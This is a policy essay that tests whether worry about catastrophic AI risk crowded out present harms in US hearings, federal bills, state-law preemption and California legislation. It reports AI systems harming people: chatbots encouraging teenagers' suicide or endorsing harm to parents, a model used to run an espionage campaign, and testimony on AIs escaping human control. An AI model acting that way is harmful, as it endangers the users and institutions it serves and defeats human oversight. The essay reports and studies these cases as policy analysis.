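Impressions of a three-hour hearing depend on which moments a reader remembers, so it helps to count exchanges. One senator's run of questions on one subject counts as a single exchange, however many witnesses answered. If the senator returns to the subject in a later turn, that counts as a new exchange. Each exchange is categorized by what the senator asked, not by the reply. Questions about a legal tool, such as a license or a right to sue, count as "other" unless the tool was aimed at one particular harm. Exchanges that could be either catastrophic risk or "other" count as catastrophic risk, which favors the crowding-out claim.

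| Category | What it includes | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | False answers, lost jobs, election fakes, privacy, copying of creative work, bias, police use, harm to children | 15 |
| Catastrophic risk | Mass death, weapons that choose targets, machines beyond human control | 5 |
| Competition | Rivalry with China or among companies | 3 |
| Other | Agencies, licenses, liability, international bodies, the companies' own affairs | 20 |

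Thirteen senators asked these 43 sets of questions. Five sets concerned catastrophic risk, only two of them clearly. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology "to kill all of us", and then to propose reforms. Blumenthal asked how soon self-aware or self-improving AI might arrive. The other three cases are doubtful. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked about drones that pick their own targets, Hirono asked about licensing in view of AGI, and Hawley asked whether to pause development. Hawley introduced his question with a list of dangers that included job losses, invasion of privacy, manipulation and damage to elections, but not extinction.

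Other readers would classify some of these exchanges differently. Job losses were mostly a forecast in 2023, and some people would treat copyright as a business dispute. Without the exchanges on jobs, artists' work and local news, 12 exchanges still concern present harms and at most five concern catastrophic risk. If Blumenthal's question about jobs is instead counted under catastrophic risk because of the sentence he quoted, the figures are 14 and six. The count also gives a brief exchange the same weight as a long one.

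Two of the witnesses had a similar impression. Late in the hearing Marcus remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman said that most of the time had gone to current risks, which he thought appropriate. A same-day memorandum by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) lists the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security.

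The largest group of questions applied to both present harms and catastrophic risks. Senators had watched Congress fail to regulate social media, and many asked who should regulate AI and whether victims could sue. A regulatory agency or a right to sue could help people harmed by a chatbot today as well as people threatened by a more dangerous model later, so these questions did not take time away from either issue.

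### July 2023

The extinction statement had appeared by July, and the subcommittee had invited three of its signatories: Amodei and two of the best-known academics who signed, Bengio and Russell. If warnings of catastrophe crowd out other topics at hearings, they should have done so at this one.

Catastrophic risks dominated the opening statements at the July 2023 hearing. In the committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Amodei divides AI risks into short-term (bias, privacy and misinformation), medium-term (misuse of AI in science) and long-term (systems that act on their own and threaten humanity). He spent his time on the medium-term risks. He said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that models could already fill in, though unreliably, some steps of making a biological weapon that are not in textbooks or on Google. He expected models to fill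 in all the missing steps within two or three years. Bengio said that human-level AI might be only years away and asked for research on defenses against "rogue AIs". Russell named bias, disinformation and employment as well-recognized risks and offered to discuss any of them, but focused on how people can keep control over machines more powerful than themselves.

In the first round of questions, no senator asked about bioweapons or loss of control. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election, because he said nothing focuses Congress like an election. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about fake campaign videos and about callers who clone a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and the livelihoods of musicians.

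At the start of the second round, Blumenthal turned to AI that might create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply on its own, and asked whether countermeasures were possible. Bengio estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, but not impossible. Later questions covered a shutdown mechanism for dangerous models, mandatory incident reports and the qualifications of testers. Hawley asked in his second turn about the supply of chips if China invaded Taiwan, and about workers in Kenya who had been paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual text for ChatGPT.

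Catastrophic risk clearly took more of this hearing than of the one in May. Two passages suggest that it also displaced something.

The first is in Blumenthal's opening remarks. In May he had said Congress should restrict or ban some uses of AI, "especially" commercial invasions of privacy and decisions that affect people's livelihoods. In July his examples of uses to limit were elections and nuclear warfare, and no longer included privacy or livelihoods. If catastrophic risks replaced present harms in a bill, the change would look like this. But a spoken list is much weaker evidence than a draft, and in the same speech he again called job losses one of the worst nightmares.

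The second came near the end, when Blumenthal asked about models that anyone can download. He mentioned a group that had modified an image generator for the "express purpose of creating nonconsensual sexual material". Bengio replied by talking about bioweapons and cyberattacks, and made a comparison to nuclear bombs. Amodei said that the risks from the open models released so far were relatively limited and that he was worried about future ones. Russell compared careless release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. None of them returned to the sexual images. Russell did propose that developers who release such models should share liability for misuse, which might still help a victim of deepfakes more than a rule written only for bioweapons would.

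In closing, however, Amodei advised Congress to set up a system of tests that would begin with whatever risk it cared about and then expand, covering misinformation now, biology in two or three years and self-copying models later. On this view, learning to test for one danger makes it easier for a regulator to test for the next, which is closer to layering than to competition for attention.

Accounts of the hearing emphasized different subjects. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about existential risk, reports that the hearing focused "a surprising amount" on that subject. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by an advocacy group with similar concerns, praises the same discussion but notes that privacy, misinformation and jobs also came up. *Blumenthal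 Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, has election security as its first heading. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists his questions on large technology companies, supply chains and offshored jobs. Measures of attention based on press coverage or summaries will therefore partly reflect what the summarizers care about.

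Time within a hearing is limited, but Congress can hold more hearings. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counts this hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. During the May hearing, another Senate committee was holding one on the government's own use of AI, and Chris Coons of Delaware announced two more, on patents and copyright. The time one subcommittee spent on bioweapons did not reduce the time available to musicians if a different subcommittee was about to hear from them.

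### Leach's study

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia or the media. She then coded the testimony statement by statement, mostly in passages of about three lines, and grouped the passages into themes while taking notes on the shared ideas about AI she found. She drew on Steven Lukes's argument that the powerful can shape what people take their own interests to be, and on Langdon Winner's argument that belief in progress can stop people from examining a new machine's politics.

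Leach found three dominant ideas. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would help with climate change and cancer, but added that current systems could not do so. Blumenthal mentioned the same benefits in July without that qualification. Russell put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach argues that benefits on this scale make almost any present harm seem acceptable, and that this sidelines victims such as older people targeted by automated scams.

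The second idea is that AI is inevitable. Dally said the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Booker had used the same image in May. Blumenthal dismissed a pause because he did not think it would happen. Leach argues that if nobody can stop or slow the technology, legislators can excuse themselves from the harder work of shaping it.

Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies build American values into their AI and that strict rules would help China. Gupta warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with Europe's focus on rights and America's focus on markets. Dally wanted any safeguards balanced against "preserving the U.S. lead".

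Her account offers an alternative to the crowding-out claim. She agrees that the hearings neglected people whom AI already harms, but she blames promised benefits and the way the industry framed the choice. Warnings of catastrophe are not among her three themes, and she mostly treats them as neglected too. She complains that Altman spoke of significant harm to the world, and Blumenthal of superhuman AI within a couple of years, yet neither would consider slowing development. That complaint is too strong, because both supported licensing, which could delay a dangerous model. But the arguments that AI is inevitable and that the US must compete with China can be used against strict rules of any kind, and they would weaken a bill on hiring software as easily as one on bioweapons.

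A defender of the crowding-out claim could answer that Russell's $14 quadrillion estimate and his fear of losing control both assume that human-level AI is coming, and that a senator who accepts this may find a biased tenant-screening program less interesting. *Nature*'s editors had made a similar argument about the image of an all-powerful machine. Leach's evidence also fits this reading, although she does not test it.

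Leach sorted the passages alone, so the study can't show whether another reader would sort them the same way. She looked for dominant ideas about progress and the public interest, and doesn't report how often each occurred or how often witnesses spoke about harm. In the May transcript, questions about present harm outnumber clear questions about catastrophe many times over. But senators seldom questioned whether companies should be building the systems at all, which is closer to what Leach means when she concludes, in effect, that harms went "largely unconsidered".

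Her figures on industry influence are also inconsistent. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her list has 21 names. Nine of the 21 worked for technology companies when they testified, and several of the academics had company ties. The choice of hearings also matters, because a series on housing discrimination or fraud against older people would have had different witnesses and might have produced different themes.

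### The Insight Forums

The day after the subcommittee's third hearing, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a separate series called the AI Insight Forums (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The forums were closed to the public, and senators mostly listened while invited experts talked to one another. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and Deborah Raji, who had complained that summer about the "sci-fi narrative".

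There were nine forums between September and December 2023:

1. an opening discussion
2. innovation
3. the workforce
4. high-impact uses, such as health care, housing and finance
5. elections and democracy
6. privacy and liability
7. transparency and copyright
8. risk, alignment and "guarding against doomsday scenarios"
9. national security

Five of the nine forums, including those on the workforce and copyright, were mainly about present harms, and one was about catastrophe. Even that one had a mixed guest list, which included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for two decades, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, which studies how technology affects people now. The agenda therefore did not favor catastrophic risk. A stronger complaint is that company executives had several hours with senators in private, and the public could not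 check what they had asked for.

### The Senate roadmap and the shadow report

The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a roadmap for the Senate's committees. They mostly asked the committees to consider legislation. Their most specific request was that the government work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defense.

On present harms, the roadmap supported a national privacy law, action against sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images, and a ban on social scoring. It also recommended that committees look for gaps in how existing laws, including anti-discrimination laws, apply to AI. On catastrophic risk, it recommended that committees work out when developers should have to test a model before release, and it called for a better definition of AGI and of the dangers it might bring. Neither part contained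 a finished rule, but the roadmap supported privacy legislation more firmly than mandatory testing.

Heinrich's role allows a partial check on the argument that crowding out works through staffing, since his office had hosted the fellow paid for by Open Philanthropy. If the fellowship had shifted the Senate's priorities toward catastrophic risk, the roadmap should show it. Its discussion of catastrophic risk is serious but brief, and it has longer passages on research funding and ordinary uses of AI. The fellow may have influenced the wording, but the published text gives little sign that catastrophic risk crowded out present harms.

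A coalition that included Accountable Tech and the AI Now Institute, two groups that campaign against the power of technology companies, quickly published a critical shadow report titled *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. The coalition objected that months of closed, industry-dominated meetings had produced a plan to subsidize the industry, with few enforceable protections. Amba Kak, who helped lead AI Now, said that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. These groups had good reason to blame talk of catastrophic risk if they thought it had displaced a civil rights chapter, but their main charge was corporate influence and delay, which is also Leach's diagnosis.

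### Competition and children, 2025

By 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers, and rivalry with China had gone from a minor topic in the hearings to a central one. Altman's testimony shows the change in mood. He had asked the Judiciary subcommittee for licensing in May 2023, but in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

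In June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), begins with the chairman, John Moolenaar, comparing AI to the space race and calling for tighter control of chip exports. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, warned that the United States could fail "if we take counsel of our fears" and slow down. The hearing fits Leach's third theme almost exactly.

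Both kinds of risk still came up in that setting. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, first showed a therapy chatbot that had approved of a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents, and praised Illinois for moving to ban such products. He then described software that could flag Uyghurs for arrest, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate machines beyond human control, and announced a bill on the safety of AGI. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued that there were two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress to set up classified tests for loss of control and weaponization, and to consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

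Krishnamoorthi used both the harmed teenager and the rogue machine to argue that AI should be safe before companies release it. In his statement, he set both concerns against the view that safety rules would let China win, and did not treat them as competing with each other.

On 16 September 2025, Hawley, by then chairman of the Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, held a hearing on chatbots and children that dealt only with present harm. Matthew Raine testified about his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia testified about her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14 and had formed an attachment to a character on the service Character.AI. A third parent spoke anonymously, and witnesses from Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association described the wider evidence. The parents, who had sued the companies, asked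 senators for safeguards and for the right to hold developers responsible. A House subcommittee also held a hearing on chatbots in November.

Recent events explain the hearing's timing more simply than the crowding-out claim does, although a present harm did get its most powerful hearing in a year when catastrophic risk was out of favor in Washington. Companion chatbots had spread widely only since 2023, Setzer died in 2024 and Raine in April 2025, and the hearing came three weeks after the Raine family filed its lawsuit. Hawley also pursued catastrophic risk alongside child safety. Thirteen days after the parents testified, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to federal tests for dangers including loss of control.

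In late 2025, AI-enabled hacking, part of the catastrophic-risk agenda, became a current problem. In November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to run much of an espionage campaign against companies and government agencies. A month later the House Homeland Security Committee questioned one of the company's researchers about it. Members asked, often in the same question, about that attack and about the far larger ones that better models might allow.

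## Federal bills in Congress and the override of state AI laws

The years of hearings produced few laws. The main exception, the Take It Down Act, addresses a present harm. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection in February 2025, the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

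Bills on chatbots and children have moved more slowly. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, counted five major bills by June 2026, none of which had become law. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the best known, the GUARD Act, in October 2025, six weeks after the bereaved parents testified. It would ban companion chatbots for minors, require companies to check users' ages, and punish companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from children or encourage suicide.

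The two senators' September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Energy Department test AI models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the testing before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. That bill has not passed either.

Other lawmakers besides Hawley and Blumenthal worked on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Cruz and Klobuchar, who wrote the Take It Down Act, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk by September 2026. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, sponsored one of the five chatbot bills and later the main House bill on frontier models. These lawmakers evidently did not feel they had to choose between the two subjects. But putting a name on a bill takes little time, and *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) describes dozens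 of AI bills in both chambers. Competition between the subjects would show up later, when committees decide which bills to vote on.

### Preemption and the 2025 moratorium

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. A federal rule can set a minimum and let states add stricter rules, or set a single standard that states may not exceed. A moratorium bars state rules without creating any federal ones.

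In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to FPF, the moratorium covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy. It would have suspended both state laws on biased hiring software and state laws on frontier models.

Cruz took up the moratorium in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses, then opposed it because she decided the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

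By November, Republicans were again seeking support for similar language (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed, and in his December order Trump told his advisers to draft a preemption bill.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as a response to the White House's call for a federal standard. The sponsors argued in a joint op-ed that a lasting policy had to be "written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

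The fullest account of the bargain is *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) by Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock writes that Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, prompted her to join. Obernolte accepted substantial duties for developers, and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

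The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out those duties. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

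The large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every six months. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. Bullock considers this much stronger than Illinois's new audit law. Illinois lets companies choose and pay their auditors under a vague standard, so he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke auditors' licenses.

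The draft also addressed some present harms. It would have raised the maximum fines for mail, wire and bank fraud from $1 million to $2 million, with heavier penalties when the offender used AI. It would also have added penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials. If AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the employer would have had to disclose this in the legal notice and estimate AI's share of the job losses. The summary lists nothing on discrimination or children's use of chatbots.

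### The three-year bar on state laws

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It would exempt laws on how people deploy and use AI, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws of general application, such as a civil rights statute that covers every employer.

The sponsors relied on that last exception. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill preserves "the ability of states and parents to protect children". American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also concludes that the draft largely preserves state authority over deployment and consumer uses. On this view, a state can still act against a landlord who uses biased screening software.

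But some harms are easiest to prevent during development. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is fit for release. A state law that forbids chatbots to encourage suicide regulates a product in use, but a company might be able to comply only by retraining the model.

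Bullock expects courts to look at such a law's effect instead of its wording. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he reasons from cases on similar phrases. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, while federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban as applied to slaughterhouses because its effect was to regulate how they operated. By the same reasoning, a rule for chatbot operators might count as a rule on AI development if only retraining the model could satisfy it.

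The two sides therefore disagreed about how many state laws the draft would override. An FAQ from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on watermarks. Bullock's list also included a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, and the Colorado law that replaced the state's algorithmic-discrimination act. He was unsure about the many state laws on children's chatbots. He worried even more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 through 2029.

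### Objections to the draft

Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups also opposed it.

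Two groups that campaign on catastrophic risk opposed the draft because it would override state laws, according to Roll Call. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms. His group had already started advertising against it in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said that state laws did far more on child safety and consumer protection.

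Bullock similarly judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written, though he called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. He thought it made no sense for a bill with strong frontier rules but no child-safety provisions to override child-safety laws. He would have accepted what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk override only state rules on the same subject.

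### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill close to what Bullock had asked for. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) bars states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage that risk, or incident reporting. A second *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill expressly leaves states free to protect minors from AI, including through rules on sexual content, self-harm and age checks.

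The table compares the two versions. The June column is based on Bullock and the FAQ from Trahan's office, and the July column is based on the text of the bill.

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Overridden for three years | Mostly overridden, with no end date |
| Texas ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly overridden | Kept |
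| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Almost certainly overridden | Kept |
| California's law on disclosing training data | Overridden | Probably kept |
| Chatbot laws for minors, such as Idaho's | Unclear | Kept |
| General civil rights and consumer law | Kept | Kept |

The clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not clearly limit them to catastrophic ones. It might therefore block a state rule requiring developers to report cases in which a model encouraged an adult to self-harm. A developer could cite the clause's broad wording, though the state could respond that the clause's heading mentions only frontier AI. The exception for minors would not cover these cases.

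That gap matters because of how the bill defines catastrophic risk. The 50 deaths or injuries, or the $1 billion in damage, must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides over a year, the federal reporting duty for harm from catastrophic risk would normally not apply.

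The federal duties grow with a developer's size. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it deploys one. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must keep a licensed assessor who judges whether their safeguards are good enough. Safeguards pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that promises cures for major diseases could argue for accepting considerable danger.

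The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power the June summary did not mention. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The sponsors had recently seen the government restrict a model by other means. On 12 June, it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

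The July bill drops the June draft's fraud penalties and layoff notices and adds an emergency power. The sponsors did not single out present-harm measures, since they cut almost everything outside the frontier rules, including AI education, research funding, cybersecurity grants and whistleblower protections. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the broader June framework, so the rest could still return separately. The July version is probably better on balance for people harmed by AI now, because they lose modest federal gains but keep state laws that the June draft would have suspended.

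The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

### The Senate draft

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a potentially stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, as the main negotiators. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

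The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text. The scope of the override matters most for present harms. It could cover three frontier statutes, as in the FRONTIER Act, or hundreds of laws, as in the moratorium Cruz had promoted the year before.

On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators in the talks disagreed about how far to go. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether a bipartisan bill would appear before the November election.

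Stan's account also includes a rare documented case of competition for committee time. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had scheduled a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess. He canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. If his explanation is accurate, a present harm displaced catastrophic risk, the reverse of what critics predicted. Chairmen sometimes give a popular reason for dropping a bill that lacks votes, and the later disagreements suggest that this one may have lacked them. Even so, Richards and colleagues were right that legislative time is scarce.

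### Proposals from October and the proposed ban

On 7 October, Democrats released separate proposals on catastrophic risk and present harms. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic risk that would give the federal government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell's document was a set of principles and the House text was a draft, so neither had reached a committee vote. Offices in different chambers had written them, and work on one had not held up the other.

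Nine days later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only after convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and said it would be rewriting that language.

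Two lawmakers on the left, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, introduced the most restrictive proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with warning traits listed in the bill, and it would pause advanced development. It has not become law, and *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Sanders had campaigned against job losses from AI the year before, so he is another lawmaker who has addressed both catastrophic risk and the present economy.

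### Whether preemption was an exchange

The June draft comes closer to trading present-harm protections for catastrophic-risk policy than anything in the European or White House record. One sponsor wanted to override state laws, the other wanted federal oversight of frontier models, and each accepted the other's proposal. Some of the state laws the draft could override protect people from present harms.

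Concern about catastrophe did not create the demand to override state laws. The House passed its moratorium in May 2025, more than a year before the Obernolte-Trahan draft, and Bullock says the moratorium offered "essentially nothing" in place of state laws. Obernolte supported preemption before he had any catastrophic-risk provisions to pair with it.

The alarm over Mythos may, however, have given preemption a better chance. Preemption alone had lost 99 to 1, but a version with frontier rules attached gained Democratic sponsors after the Mythos announcement. Without that alarm, Obernolte might still have been looking for a partner, and the Texas and Colorado laws would have been safer for those seven weeks. If so, lawmakers would have risked protections against deepfakes and discrimination to get something they considered more urgent, even though they had not forgotten those harms. Richards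 and colleagues did not describe this kind of crowding out.

State bills on frontier AI may also have provoked some of the campaign for preemption. Developers had fought such bills in California since 2024, and a federal override aimed at them could block other state laws too. But supporters of the moratorium mostly complained about the number of state AI bills, roughly a thousand in 2025, and most of those did not concern catastrophic risk.

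The July bill considerably weakens the case that federal frontier rules come in exchange for overriding state laws on present harms. After the objections, the sponsors kept the frontier rules and removed most of the threat to those state laws. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both versions, credited advice from researchers, experts and civil society groups for the improvement. The same six members sponsored both versions, so they evidently did not need to override Colorado's law or chatbot laws to keep their coalition together. The July bill mainly replaces state catastrophic-risk rules with federal ones.

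Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that had welcomed parts of Trump's Action Plan, paid for advertisements against preemption instead of accepting the June terms. This counts against the idea that people worried about catastrophe care little about present harms, since people with those priorities should have accepted the terms. It also counts against the suggestion that such groups stop fighting once they have won part of what they want.

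None of these bills has yet overridden a state law, and all of them will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) says Democrats will then control both chambers. Their bills must still survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. The group will probably have to continue. Overriding state laws is among the White House's most consistent requests on AI, so Democrats who want binding frontier rules may again have to offer preemption to get them signed.

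## California's AI bills, 2024 to 2026

Many of the state laws that Congress might override are California's. The state's legislature took up catastrophic risk each year from 2024 to 2026, along with many bills on present harms. Democrats controlled both houses and Gavin Newsom was governor throughout. If catastrophic-risk bills crowd out present-harm bills, the present-harm bills should have done worse in the years when a catastrophic-risk bill did well.

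Senate bill numbers begin with SB, and Assembly bill numbers begin with AB. A bill must pass committees and a floor vote in both houses. An author who expects to lose can move a bill to the inactive file, where it stays until someone revives it or the two-year session ends.

### SB 1047 and the laws of 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled. The bill passed both houses in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on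 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected to the bill's use of cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. He argued that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one, so this rule could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

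Newsom's veto message also mentions bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks", such as deepfakes, loss of privacy and workplace disruption. He cited more than a dozen laws he had signed in the previous month as evidence that California was already acting on known risks. He thus used present-harm laws to help justify vetoing a catastrophic-risk bill.

The governor's office gave the total as 17, but its announcement, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), lists 18. Fourteen of them address present harms:

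- four on sexual images, including AI-made images of children and of identifiable adults
- three on deceptive or AI-made election material
- two on digital copies of performers, living and dead
- two on transparency, one about training data and one about marking AI-made content
- two on health care, including insurers' use of AI to approve treatment
- one on personal information stored in AI systems

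Three of the others concern schools or the legal definition of AI. The last, SB 896, covers both kinds of risk. It requires the state to disclose when it uses generative AI to communicate with people, and orders an analysis of threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties.

KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct* called some of the narrower bills "sleeper hits" and noted that they got much less publicity than Wiener's. A researcher who measured crowding out by press coverage might well have found it in California that summer, even though those bills became law and Wiener's failed.

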